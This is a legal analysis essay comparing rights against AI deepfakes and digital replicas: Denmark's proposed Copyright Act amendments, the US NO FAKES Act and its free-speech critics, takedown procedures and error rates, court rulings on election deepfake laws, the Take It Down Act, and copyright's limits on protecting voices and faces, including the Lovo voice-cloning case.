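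Both Yin and Lehmann sued defendants within reach of their own courts. The actress Khushi Kapoor had a harder task in August 2026, when she complained about SeaArt, a Hong Kong company whose image generator displayed AI pictures of her, and JanitorAI, a Delaware company that hosted chatbots posing as her. In *Khushi Kapoor v. Ashok Kumar/John Doe & Ors* (2026), a Delhi High Court judge barred both companies from exploiting Kapoor's identity until the next hearing, on December 18, and told two Indian ministries to have internet providers block a list of links within 36 hours. Only six of those links led to SeaArt and two to JanitorAI; most of the others led to posters for sale.

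Blocking works without the companies' cooperation, but only inside India and only for the listed pages. If SeaArt ignored the order, a user could generate a new picture of Kapoor at an unlisted address the same day. She would struggle to enforce the order in Delaware, because US courts generally recognize only final foreign judgments. The order was most effective against a stock-photo business in India, which it required to remove 91 links to photographs of Kapoor at film events and out in Mumbai. The court did not describe any of those photographs as fake.

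## The attempt to join the two: Denmark's right in one's own face and voice

Germany has kept its consent rule for portraits inside a copyright statute since 1907, and Denmark's government wants to do something similar for AI imitations. Its bill would amend the Danish Copyright Act so that people could object to a realistic digital copy of their face or voice, even if someone else owned every photograph and recording of them.

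### A bill that many accounts call a law

The Danish rules are not in force, though lawyers and journalists often write as if they were, as Olson (2026) does in the title *Denmark's unique deepfake law*. Nine parties agreed on the plan in June 2025, and the Ministry of Culture's first draft, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, set a start date of March 31, 2026. The version Denmark sent to the European Commission in October 2025 moved the date to July 1. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, did not put the bill to parliament until October 8, 2026. She hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). As far as public reports show, parliament had not held a final vote by early December.

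An EU directive required Denmark to notify the Commission of its proposed rules on online services. The Commission sent comments on February 3, 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). A government has to take such comments into account, but they do not block a bill.

The notified version, the Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025), comes with long explanatory notes on how courts should read it. Some details may have changed since then, but Stampe's bill has the same two protections, and Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the same exception for satire.

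### What people could object to

Section 73a would forbid sharing with the public, without a person's consent, a realistic, digitally generated imitation of their physical characteristics, including appearance, voice and movements. Imitating one characteristic would be enough if people would mistake the copy for the person, as they might with a distinctive voice. The ban would cover imitations made with any digital tool, including simple editing software. Everyone, including foreigners, would have this right until 50 years after the year of their death. The draft does not specify who could consent on a dead person's behalf.

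"Realistic" means likely to cause confusion. In the ministry's examples, an imitation with discreet fangs or elven ears might still be banned, but one with neon green skin and pink eyes probably wouldn't be. A painted portrait isn't banned either, because nobody would confuse a painting with reality.

The ministry thinks an imitation clearly labeled as digitally generated will not normally cause confusion, so section 73a would not normally cover it. A student whose classmate posted a fake nude of her with "made with AI" across the bottom might therefore have no claim under the section, although the picture could humiliate her as much as an unlabeled one. She would then have to rely on the Criminal Code, which already covers manipulated sexual images. German law on portraits does not require confusion.

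Section 73a covers only publication. It would not stop people from making imitations for a private party, or require a developer to get consent before training a model on someone's recordings. But a person who published an imitation would be liable even if they had not meant to break the law, and would have to prove that the person imitated had agreed. Consent must be specific and informed, and people could withdraw it at any time for future publication, although a contract might make withdrawal expensive.

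A separate provision, section 65a, would protect performers, whose existing neighboring right in Denmark does not extend to imitations. It would cover an AI imitation of a singer performing a new song, or of an author reading a book aloud. This protection would also last until 50 years after the performer's death. A fake television interview with the same singer would fall under section 73a, because an interview is not a performance. Human impersonators and look-alike bands could carry on as before.

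Section 65a would protect only citizens and residents of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Drake, a Canadian, would probably have to rely on section 73a against "Heart on My Sleeve". The bill would also give the ordinary rights of performers to acrobats, magicians and others who perform no literary or artistic work. Lawmakers denied them these rights in 1961 because they found the word "artist" hard to define.

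The proposal would not give Danes copyright in their own faces, despite some headlines saying so. The person in a genuine photograph would gain no new control over its use. Section 65a extends neighboring rights. Section 73a shares some of their features, such as a fixed term after death, but it protects neither a work nor a performance. The ministry places Section 73a outside both copyright and the Act's chapter on neighboring rights, and wants to rename the statute the "Copyright etc. Act" to make this clear.

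### Satire and its limit

Section 73a exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of society or people in power. It doesn't cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as their life, health, reputation or property. The ministry's examples are a parody in which a realistic chief of police urges people to take the law into their own hands, and a fake celebrity who tells viewers to make large financial transactions. It doesn't matter whether the publisher knew that the imitation was misleading.

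The most important factor is how obvious the joke is. A video would have to be recognizable as satire from both its pictures and its sound, since many people watch social media with the sound off. Politicians and other public figures would have to tolerate more than private people.

Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", and a member of parliament raised the objection with the government in Kulturudvalget's *Spørgsmål 29*, a question from the culture committee. The notes do define the term, but broadly, as untrue, misleading or erroneous information that could lead to harm. Much satire is untrue on purpose, so a satirist's legal protection would depend on whether a judge thought viewers could tell it was untrue.

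Somebody turned a picture from Stampe's profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She found it deeply intrusive, and said a satire label at the end or a satirical website did not change that. Yet the notified draft might well allow such a video, because clear marking counts in the publisher's favor. Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it.

### Why the government chose the Copyright Act

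The plan began under Stampe's predecessor, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, who wanted everyone to have a right to their own body, voice and facial features, according to Artisten's *We must legislate on the right to own voice and body*. The ministry accepts that several Danish laws already cover some deepfakes, but each has a limit that section 73a would remove.

| Existing Danish law | What limits it |
|---|---|
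| Identity theft, Criminal Code | The publisher must have acted intentionally, and the manipulation must be improper |
| Defamation, Criminal Code | The content must be liable to offend the person's honor |
| Marketing Practices Act | The use must be commercial |
| Judge-made rules on personal images | Outside commercial use, the outcome depends on the circumstances |
| Data protection law | It gives way where it conflicts with freedom of expression, and it protects the dead for only ten years |

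Under section 73a, a person would have the right without registering it. She would not have to show harm unless the imitation was mainly satire. The government's main aim is to give her a clear ground for getting platforms to remove the imitation. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal material, so the bill mainly needs to make such imitations illegal.

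That reasoning does not require copyright law. The DSA covers anything that breaks EU or member state law, so a separate Danish statute on deepfakes would have the same effect. The ministry gives two other reasons for choosing the Copyright Act. Section 73a is closely related to the protection of performers, which clearly belongs there, and the Act already governs many of the photographs and recordings that people use to make imitations. These are reasons of convenience, but the choice has consequences for performers.

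### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a nurse in Aarhus finds a TikTok video in which a realistic copy of her tells parents not to vaccinate their children. Article 16 of the DSA requires TikTok to let anyone report illegal material electronically. Her notice would give the video's address, her name and email, a statement that she is acting in good faith, and an explanation of why the video is illegal.

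The explanation is the difficult part today. It has to be precise and well substantiated, as Karttunen points out in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a briefing for the European Parliament. Without a lawyer, the nurse would struggle to argue that an anonymous uploader had committed identity theft. Under section 73a, she could write that the video is a realistic copy of her and that she never agreed to it.

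TikTok would have to confirm receipt of the notice, decide on it in a timely and diligent way, and tell her the result. The DSA sets no deadline in hours. If TikTok removed the video, it would have to give the uploader its reasons. The uploader could appeal to TikTok free of charge, then go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding, or to court. The nurse could do the same if TikTok refused to remove the video. The Danish bill would add no procedure of its own, unlike the NO FAKES Act.

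After receiving a notice, TikTok risks losing its protection from liability only if a careful host could see that the material was illegal without a detailed legal examination. The fake vaccine video should meet that test. But if the uploader had put the copy of the nurse in a sketch about hospital cuts, TikTok would have to judge whether the sketch was mainly satire and whether it could seriously harm anyone. It might leave the sketch up without losing its protection, and the nurse would then have to go to court to get it removed.

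Removal might also do less than the nurse hoped. Karttunen expects large platforms to comply by blocking the video only in Denmark, so parents in Sweden could still watch it. The DSA bars countries from imposing a general duty to monitor uploads, so she might have to report new copies one by one.

A Danish singer would be in a stronger position than the nurse. Section 65a would apply the Danish version of Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which makes sharing platforms such as YouTube directly responsible for what their users upload. To avoid liability, a platform must try to obtain a license, block material that rights holders have identified, and keep removed material from returning. Section 73a has no equivalent. The singer could also claim reasonable payment for the use and compensation under the Copyright Act, while the nurse would have to seek damages under general civil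 law. A court could order the imitation off the platform in both cases, but neither section carries a criminal penalty.

### A category mistake?

Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright scholar, responded to the Danish plan in an August 2025 blog post titled "Right idea, wrong legal framework". In *Spørgsmål 26* (2025), Kulturudvalget asked the minister to respond to the post. Two legal scholars in Barcelona, Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), make the fullest version of the criticism in *Copyright or personality rights?* Like the U.S. Copyright Office, they argue that copyright rewards people for making something, and nobody makes their own face. Even neighboring rights, which do not require originality, protect some creative, technical or organizational effort. In their view, a right against impersonation should rest on human dignity, and putting it in a copyright statute would blur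 both areas of law.

The draft answers part of this objection. The ministry agrees that section 73a is not copyright, and says it supplements Denmark's unwritten personality rights without replacing them. The section also works much like a personality right. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro contrast copyright, whose exceptions the statute lists, with image rights, which judges weigh against freedom of expression. The notes to section 73a require the same weighing. Their paper also quotes the section as offering "IP protection", but the notified text does not contain that phrase. The remaining objection is that judges may interpret a rule by the statute around it, and that other European lawmakers may copy the label along with the rule.

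Their concern about trade is stronger. Copyright exists partly so that owners can sell permission, and Hugenholtz warned that deepfakes could become a "licensing opportunity". The draft limits this for ordinary people. Consent under section 73a is revocable, and the ministry excluded the section from collective licensing because personal characteristics are so closely tied to the individual. Under the notes, people can still transfer the consent and the right to later use of the imitation by agreement.

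Performers would have much less protection against trade in imitations of them. Section 65a adopts the Copyright Act's rules on transferring rights and on royalties, and it allows collective licensing, which in Denmark can cover performers who never joined the organization that grants the license. In Kulturudvalget's *Spørgsmål 30* (2025), the opposition politician Katrine Daugaard asked whether the minister expected performers to license deepfakes of their own performances. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro set section 65a aside as the less controversial of the two sections, but their argument about commodification fits it better than it fits section 73a. The bill would not apply to agreements that performers signed before it took effect.

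The two scholars instead recommend Spain's 1982 law on honor, privacy and one's own image, which they think can deal with deepfakes without major reform. The law would probably protect a Spanish nurse well against a fake picture, but it is weaker on voices, which it mentions only in connection with advertising, commercial and similar uses.

### Similar plans in other EU countries

A Dutch draft bill would create a neighboring right against deepfakes, and Hugenholtz's criticism applies to it too. The Dutch cabinet does not support following Denmark. In September 2025 the outgoing justice minister, Foort van Oosten, told parliament that existing law was sufficient, according to PONT Data & Privacy's *Cabinet* (2025). Karttunen reported that Denmark's culture minister said Ireland intended to adopt similar rules.

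Denmark promoted its approach while it chaired the EU's Council of Ministers in the second half of 2025. Ministers from every member state except Hungary signed a declaration that citizens "must be protected against digital replicas of their personal characteristics without consent". The declaration does not commit them to using copyright law, and several governments told Denmark that the problem went beyond copyright. France and Italy have chosen to use criminal law instead, according to IP Helpdesk.

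The EU plan with the most momentum is narrower than Denmark's. In June 2026 the European Parliament backed an EU-wide ban on AI for sexualized deepfakes (Kammer 2026, *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes*). The ban would not help the nurse in Aarhus. Karttunen suggested that the Danish bill may show the need for a new EU-wide category of illegal content. Such a category would let her have the video removed in Sweden as well.

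## The case against a new right: free speech and narrower laws

Opponents of the NO FAKES Act think most realistic imitations of people are lawful speech and that Congress should target the harmful ones with narrower laws. In June 2026, ten organizations signed a letter against the bill, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group; the American Civil Liberties Union; and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. FIRE's essay on the 2025 version of the bill, *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, accepts that the law can punish fraud and defamation and that state publicity law can police advertising, but objects to extending the same control to films, news and everyday posts. Senator Ted Cruz, who blocked the bill in September over satire, had already sponsored a narrower law, the Take It Down Act, which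 covers sexual images.

The bill's sponsors reply that AI has changed what an imitation can do. Chris Coons told the Judiciary Committee that replicas make people appear to say and do things they never did, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. He said all Americans should decide how others use their voice and likeness.

### How courts weigh a likeness against speech

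American judges have dealt with this conflict for decades without agreeing on one test. California's comes from *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup, an artist, drew the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the drawing on T-shirts and prints, and the company that owned the comedians' publicity rights sued him. The California Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a work that transforms a likeness by adding significant creative elements. Judges ask whether the likeness is raw material for something new or the "very sum and substance" of the work. Saderup lost because his drawing was skillful but literal. Two years later, the same court protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human worms.

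Video game companies lost three cases under this test. In 2011 a California appeals court ruled for the band No Doubt against Activision, whose game *Band Hero* let users make exact avatars of the band's members perform other groups' songs. In 2013 two federal appeals courts ruled against Electronic Arts over its college football games, which copied real athletes' builds, jersey numbers and biographical details but left out their names. The company argued that the games contained much other creative work and that users could alter the avatars. Both courts looked mainly at how the games used the athletes, and found that the games showed them realistically, playing football. A dissenting judge in each case thought the majority should have considered the game as a whole.

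"Heart on My Sleeve" would have a similar problem under this test. A realistic replica is by definition close to a literal likeness, so a defendant would have to show that what the replica says or does is transformative. Ghostwriter977 wrote a new melody and lyrics, but the synthetic Drake does what the real one is famous for.

The Rogers test favors speakers more. In 1989 Ginger Rogers lost a case over Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, about two Italian cabaret performers who had imitated her and Fred Astaire. The Second Circuit held that the title was not a false endorsement, because it was artistically relevant to the film and did not explicitly mislead anyone about the film's source or content. To win her publicity claim, she would have needed to show that the title was wholly unrelated to the film or a disguised advertisement for something else. Under that rule, it doesn't matter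 how literal the likeness is. But both courts in the football cases declined to apply Rogers to publicity claims, and in 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed its use in trademark cases.

A 2016 Ninth Circuit decision may be a more serious obstacle to the bill. Jeffrey Sarver, an Army bomb-disposal expert, said that the makers of *The Hurt Locker* had modeled their hero on him. The court held that applying California's publicity law to the film would restrict speech because of its content, and that the state had no compelling reason to do so. It distinguished Sarver from the human cannonball in *Zacchini* and the college athletes, who had built up the economic value of their performances. On this reasoning, Drake has a better constitutional claim than an unknown nurse, yet the bill gives them the same right. The bill's supporters can answer that an actor played the hero of *The Hurt Locker*,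 so nobody thought they were watching Sarver. A replica can deceive people in a way an actor usually can't.

### What fair use does that the bill does not

Copyright law has its own protection for speech, fair use, which judges developed for more than a century before Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act in 1976. The statute lists criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples, and courts have since approved other uses, such as recording a television program to watch later and showing small versions of pictures in search results.

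In *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) objected that the bill's exclusions are a closed list. Judges could not add to it, so anyone with a worthwhile use that Congress had not foreseen would have to argue that the Constitution protects it. Film studios wanted a closed list because it is more predictable. But the bill protects only "bona fide" commentary and satire that is "consistent with the public interest", and neither phrase has a settled meaning in this context. Speakers would lose the flexibility of fair use without gaining much certainty.

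Fair use is not very predictable either. When the California court created its test in 2001, it cited Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits as work that might be transformative. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Warhol's foundation over licensing his portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine that could have licensed the photograph it was based on.

### The exclusions applied to two real works

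The bill would not apply to anything published before it became law, but two existing works show how its exclusions might operate. The first is a fake campaign ad published in July 2024 by Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan". In it, an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled the ad as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The second is *Roadrunner*, a 2021 documentary about the chef and television host Anthony Bourdain, who had died three years earlier. The director, Morgan Neville, used software to make Bourdain's voice read a few lines that Bourdain had written but never recorded. Many viewers learned of this only when Neville mentioned it in an interview.

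| Exclusion | Main condition | Kohls's ad | *Roadrunner* |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, public affairs and sports | The replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it | Unlikely, though a news report about the ad could play it | Unlikely |
| Documentary, history and biography | The replica does not give a false impression that the person took part | Unlikely | Doubtful, because many viewers thought they were hearing Bourdain |
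| Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody | The use is bona fide and consistent with the public interest | Probably | Weak |
| Fleeting or negligible use | None | No, because the voice narrates the whole ad | Arguable, because the lines are short |
| Advertising for a work covered above | The replica is relevant to that work | Would cover a trailer for the ad | Depends on whether the film qualifies |

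Kohls's ad should qualify as satire, but politicians will often deny that a video they dislike is satire. According to Inserra, Senator Peter Welch of Vermont, who cosponsors the bill, said that it was needed to stop an AI ad attacking Representative Becca Balint because the ad "was not satire". Balint cosponsors the House version. Welch looks wrong if the ad criticized Balint's record, since the exclusion also covers criticism and commentary. Still, his remark supports the opponents' fear that politicians would use the bill against their critics.

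*Roadrunner* is a harder case. FIRE thinks the condition about false impressions cancels the exclusion for documentaries, since a realistic recreation of a person tends to look authentic. That goes too far, because a director could tell the audience that the voice is synthetic. Under a separate clause, a disclaimer is no defense to a claim, but a court could still treat it as evidence that the film created no false impression. The bill doesn't make this clear, and it would be much easier for documentary makers to follow if its sponsors added a sentence on disclosure. In Denmark's draft, a clear label would normally take an imitation outside the ban.

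The rule for music is stricter. If a documentary about Johnny Cash used a cloned Cash song on its soundtrack, the exclusion for documentaries would apply only as far as the First Amendment required.

FIRE's best-known example is a fourth-grade teacher who shows her class an AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. The 2026 version exempts accredited nonprofit schools and their staff for noncommercial activity. A history channel that earns money from YouTube ads would still need the exclusion for documentaries. FIRE also worries that news organizations would need a lawyer before reporting on a political deepfake. That seems unlikely to be a serious problem, because the deepfake would be the subject of the report. A program that used cloned voices to reenact a leaked conversation would have more reason to seek legal advice.

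None of the exclusions applies to a replica shown in sexually explicit conduct, even if it is satire. In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court protected a parody ad in *Hustler* magazine that had the preacher Jerry Falwell describing incest with his mother, partly because no reasonable reader would have believed it. Someone who made a realistic AI video on the same theme would have to rely on the Constitution alone, and their argument would be weaker because viewers might believe the video.

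### Getting a video restored

EFF objects mainly to the takedown procedure, which it calls a "heckler's veto" because one complaint can remove lawful speech. Earlier versions of the bill gave the person who posted the material no formal way to object. The 2026 version adds a counter-notice, which the sponsors presented as better protection for free speech (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*).

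If the bill were in force and Harris's lawyers complained to YouTube about Kohls's ad ten days before an election, they could sign the notice electronically. Once YouTube removed the ad, Kohls would have to sign his counter-notice by hand in front of a notary. It would have to include his address, phone number and email, a statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, a short explanation of why the ad was lawful, and his agreement that Harris could sue him in federal court.

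YouTube could then restore the ad, but the bill would not require it to. Before restoring it, YouTube would have to send Harris's lawyers a copy of the counter-notice and wait at least 14 days, by which time the election would be over. The bill sets no maximum wait. If Harris sued during the wait, YouTube would have to keep the ad offline, though no judge would have considered whether it was satire.

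Copyright's procedure is also slow, but it is better for the uploader. Under the DMCA, an electronic signature is enough, with no notary required. A host that wants protection against the uploader's claims must restore the material within 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner sues first.

An uploader who sent a false counter-notice without considering in good faith whether it was true would owe at least $25,000, five times the minimum for posting the replica. Kohls would owe nothing for an honest mistake about the law, but the penalty might still deter an amateur who was unsure of it. The same penalty would apply to people who send false takedown notices. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, a post for EFF, thought the penalties for bad-faith notices were too weak to deter a malicious sender. They are considerably tougher than the DMCA's, but the uploader would still have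 to find a lawyer and prove what the sender had considered. The counter-notice gives uploaders the right of reply that critics said they lacked, but it does not resolve the complaint about speed, which matters most for political speech.

EFF is also right that the bill doesn't protect a host that honestly but wrongly decides that a replica is satire. But it exaggerates the likely cost, because the $750,000 maximum it cites applies only to careless services. Still, a host would earn almost nothing from a single amateur parody, so it would have little reason to risk even $25,000. The sponsors could largely meet EFF's objection by extending the lower liability for hosts that reasonably believe the material is not a replica to hosts that reasonably believe an exclusion applies.

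Some other criticisms misread the bill. It does not protect style, though Trendacosta wrote that it would give people a property right in their "general style." Its filtering duty covers only later uploads that match a reported file, but Trendacosta wrote that it would require filters that catch anything that might be a replica, and Inserra wrote that hosts would have to find copies already on the site.

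His concern about anonymity is more serious. State courts usually want evidence, or weigh the speaker's interests, before they order a host to identify an anonymous critic. The bill, like the DMCA, lets a court clerk issue the subpoena. Hosts can challenge a subpoena after they receive it. In 2022 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out a copyright subpoena for the name of a Twitter user who had mocked a private-equity billionaire, holding that the posts were protected speech and fair use. But Twitter had paid lawyers to fight the subpoena, and a small host might hand over the name instead.

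NetChoice, a technology trade group, called the bill's counter-notice system "unworkable" and warned that hosts would remove too much, according to Roll Call. YouTube and TikTok support the bill, but their support is weak evidence that speech would be safe, because a large host can protect itself by removing whatever people complain about. Its users would bear most of the harm from mistaken removals.

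### How often copyright takedowns go wrong

Experience with the DMCA gives some idea of how many mistakes to expect. Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter reported in 2006 that about 30% of the nearly 900 notices they studied, mostly to Google, raised obvious legal questions. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined about 1,800 requests, nearly all automated, sampled from more than 108 million made over six months of 2013. About 4% targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Another 28% or so had other weaknesses, such as a possible fair use or too little information to find the material.

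The same researchers looked separately at Google Image Search, where individuals and small businesses sent many of the requests. They found 70% of the requests questionable, but one sender accounted for many of those. Without that sender, the figure was a little over a third. Inserra cites a range of 5% to 70% for false or improper reports. Much of that range depends on whether researchers count only requests about the wrong work or also those a lawyer might contest.

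According to newer figures from YouTube, copyright owners made about 722 million claims through its automated matching system in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them but won about 60% of the disputes, which comes to roughly 2.2 million mistaken claims. YouTube also reported that more than 8% of the videos targeted through its public web form were the subject of abusive removal requests, a far higher rate than for its restricted tools. Anyone could use the bill's procedure, so the public form is probably the better guide.

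Replica complaints might also be harder to judge than copyright complaints. A host can compare a song with the original, but it can't easily tell whether a recording is fake, whether the person agreed to it or whether a joke is in the public interest. The closest comparison may be Europe's "right to be forgotten", under which people ask Google to remove search results about themselves. Google turns down about half of these requests, according to the company data that Inserra cites. Many of the rejected requests must have been honest mistakes about what the law allows. Under the bill, a host that turned down half of its complaints would take a legal risk with each refusal.

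### California's election laws in court

Courts have already considered laws against political deepfakes. Kohls sued California on the day in September 2024 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two such laws, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the social network X later brought their own challenges. One of the laws, AB 2839, banned materially deceptive AI content about candidates, election officials and voting if it was likely to damage a candidate or undermine confidence in an election's result. Anyone who received such content could sue, and satirists could avoid liability only by adding a disclaimer.

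Judge John Mendez struck down California's AB 2839 on August 29, 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the fake Joe Biden robocalls that told New Hampshire voters to stay home in 2024. But the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored fakes that helped one, which he treated as viewpoint discrimination. He thought California had less restrictive options, such as banning only lies about when and where to vote, or encouraging fact-checking. The required disclaimer was so large that it would often fill the screen, and Mendez wrote that it "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, partly because the state's own lawyer would not say whether it covered Kohls's Harris ad.

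The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. Mendez held that section 230 displaced it as applied to X and the video site Rumble. He did not decide their free-speech claims (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025).

California appealed, and the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) supported the challengers. Mendez's orders protect only the people and companies that sued. But in September 2026 Susan Watters, a federal judge in Montana, also ruled for a political action committee in a case over a new law on election deepfakes, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

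The NO FAKES Act could still survive despite these rulings. The section 230 ruling would not apply to it, because one federal law does not displace another the way it displaces state law, and the bill classifies its right as intellectual property. The bill also covers flattering and unflattering replicas alike, doesn't require satirists to use a label, and allows lawsuits only by the person imitated or by a company or heir with rights from them. Mendez suggested that California could limit lawsuits to candidates whom false speech had actually harmed. But the bill doesn't require harm or deception, which he thought important, and its phrase "consistent with the public interest" may be as vague as the phrases he rejected. A court that followed him would probably be more willing to let the bill apply to a deceptive ad than to a political video that nobody believed.

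### Laws against particular harms

The Take It Down Act is the main federal example of the narrower approach. Cruz introduced it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who also sponsors the NO FAKES Act, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI fakes that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors generally must show that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors.

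The first conviction came in 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty after using AI to make sexual images of women he was harassing. Prosecutors did not need a new property right, and the harm did not depend on whether the women's faces had market value.

The act has also required platforms to offer a takedown procedure since May 19, 2026. They must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties, and victims can't sue under the act.

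This law's procedure protects speech less than the NO FAKES Act's would. It has no counter-notice and no penalty for false requests, and a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is not liable. EFF opposed the law for reasons like these. The law is still less dangerous to speech than the NO FAKES Act, mainly because it covers so little, and few people need a realistic sexual fake of somebody to make a political point. But someone could misuse the procedure to remove a lawful picture, and the law would give whoever posted it no right to have it restored.

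Opponents would deal with most other harms through existing law. Fraud law covers a fake celebrity selling a bogus investment, defamation law covers a damaging lie that viewers take as fact, and state publicity law covers an unauthorized ad. The sponsors answer that these laws leave too many people out. *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (MusicRow, 2026) summarizes supporters' claims that the bill protects every American, not only celebrities, and reduces litigation by creating one national rule. The claim of a single rule is exaggerated because many state laws would survive, but the sponsors are right that existing law leaves gaps. If the Tennessee teenager's classmate posted a sexual fake of her, the Take It Down Act would apply. If he posted a realistic fake of her shoplifting, she might have a defamation claim, but only if people believed it, and no federal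 law would make the host remove it.

The narrower approach would help performers least. Someone could release a new album in a singer's cloned voice, with "AI-generated" on the cover, without lying to anyone. The album would be neither fraud nor a sexual image, and in a state whose publicity law covers only advertising, the singer might have no claim. FIRE would accept that result to protect free expression, while the sponsors wrote their bill largely to prevent it.

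## Does copyright reach a face or a voice?

In the United States, nobody owns a copyright in a voice or a face. Copyright therefore rarely helps a singer whose cloned voice appears on a stranger's album, even when state publicity law does not help her either. It sometimes even defeats a publicity claim that she would otherwise win.

### Why a voice or a face is not a work

Copyright protects only works fixed in a copy stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce for more than a brief moment, according to the definition on govinfo, the US government's site for official documents. A singer's recording of a song qualifies, but her voice does not, because no recording contains all the sounds she can make. A face is more stable than a sound, but it has no author. In 2005 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a model's suit over old photographs of her that L'Oreal kept using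 to sell hair products. It held that a person's likeness is neither fixed nor authored, even when it appears in a copyrighted photograph.

Copyright covers only particular pictures and recordings of a person, which often belong to a photographer or a company rather than to that person. When the singer Debra Laws signed with Elektra in 1979, the label got the sole right to copyright her master recordings and to license them forever.

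Film actors usually don't own a copyright in their performances. Cindy Lee Garcia took a small part in what she thought was an adventure film, but her performance appeared in an anti-Islamic video on YouTube with a different line dubbed over her voice. She claimed a copyright in the five-second performance. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that she was unlikely to have one, partly because separate copyrights for every actor would make films almost impossible to license.

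### Why sound-alikes are legal

Someone who restages a film scene with new actors may infringe the film's copyright even without using any of the original footage. The right in a sound recording is much narrower. Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (1994), lets the owner control only copies that recapture the "actual sounds" of the recording and new versions that rearrange or alter those sounds. The owner has no claim over a recording made entirely of other sounds, however closely they imitate the original.

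A covers band can therefore record a note-for-note version of a hit without the label's permission, although it still has to license the song from the composer or publisher. The same rule protects a voice clone, because the model generates new sounds and the label owns only the sounds in its own recording. The rule does not cover output that includes a sample of that recording, because the output then no longer consists "entirely" of other sounds.

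### The voice actors' case against Lovo

In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (July 2025), Judge J. Paul Oetken of a New York federal court applied section 114(b) to AI voices. Lovo sold a text-to-speech service called Genny. Because the case was at an early stage, the judge had to assume the facts in the actors' complaint were true.

Lovo hired both actors through Fiverr, a website for freelancers, without identifying itself. In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg", whom the complaint identifies as a Lovo co-founder, asked Linnea Sage to record what he described as test scripts for radio ads. He told her the recordings were for internal use only and paid her $400. In May 2020 an anonymous user, later revealed to be a Lovo employee, hired Paul Lehrman for $1,200. Before delivering the recordings, Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that they would be used only for the user's research project.

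In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast partly narrated by a voice that sounded exactly like Lehrman's. The podcast's producers had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". It had also played Sage's real recording beside the clone of her voice in a pitch to investors. When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo replied that it had full permission, the two voices sold poorly and it had removed them. The actors say the voices stayed available.

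They sued in May 2024. Oetken ruled on each of their main claims separately.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright, for using Sage's real recording in promotion | Survived | Lovo had copied the recording itself, and its Fiverr license did not cover promotion |
| Copyright, for training Genny on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors could try again | The complaint never explained what training involves |
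| Copyright, for the cloned voices | Dismissed | Section 114(b) permits imitation |
| Copyright, for helping customers infringe | Dismissed | The complaint showed no customer copying a recording |
| Trademark, for false association | Dismissed | The voices were products and did not serve as brands |
| Trademark, for false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo openly sold the voices as clones |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | A "voice" includes an AI copy of it |
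| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it lacked |
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages limited how Lovo could use the recordings |

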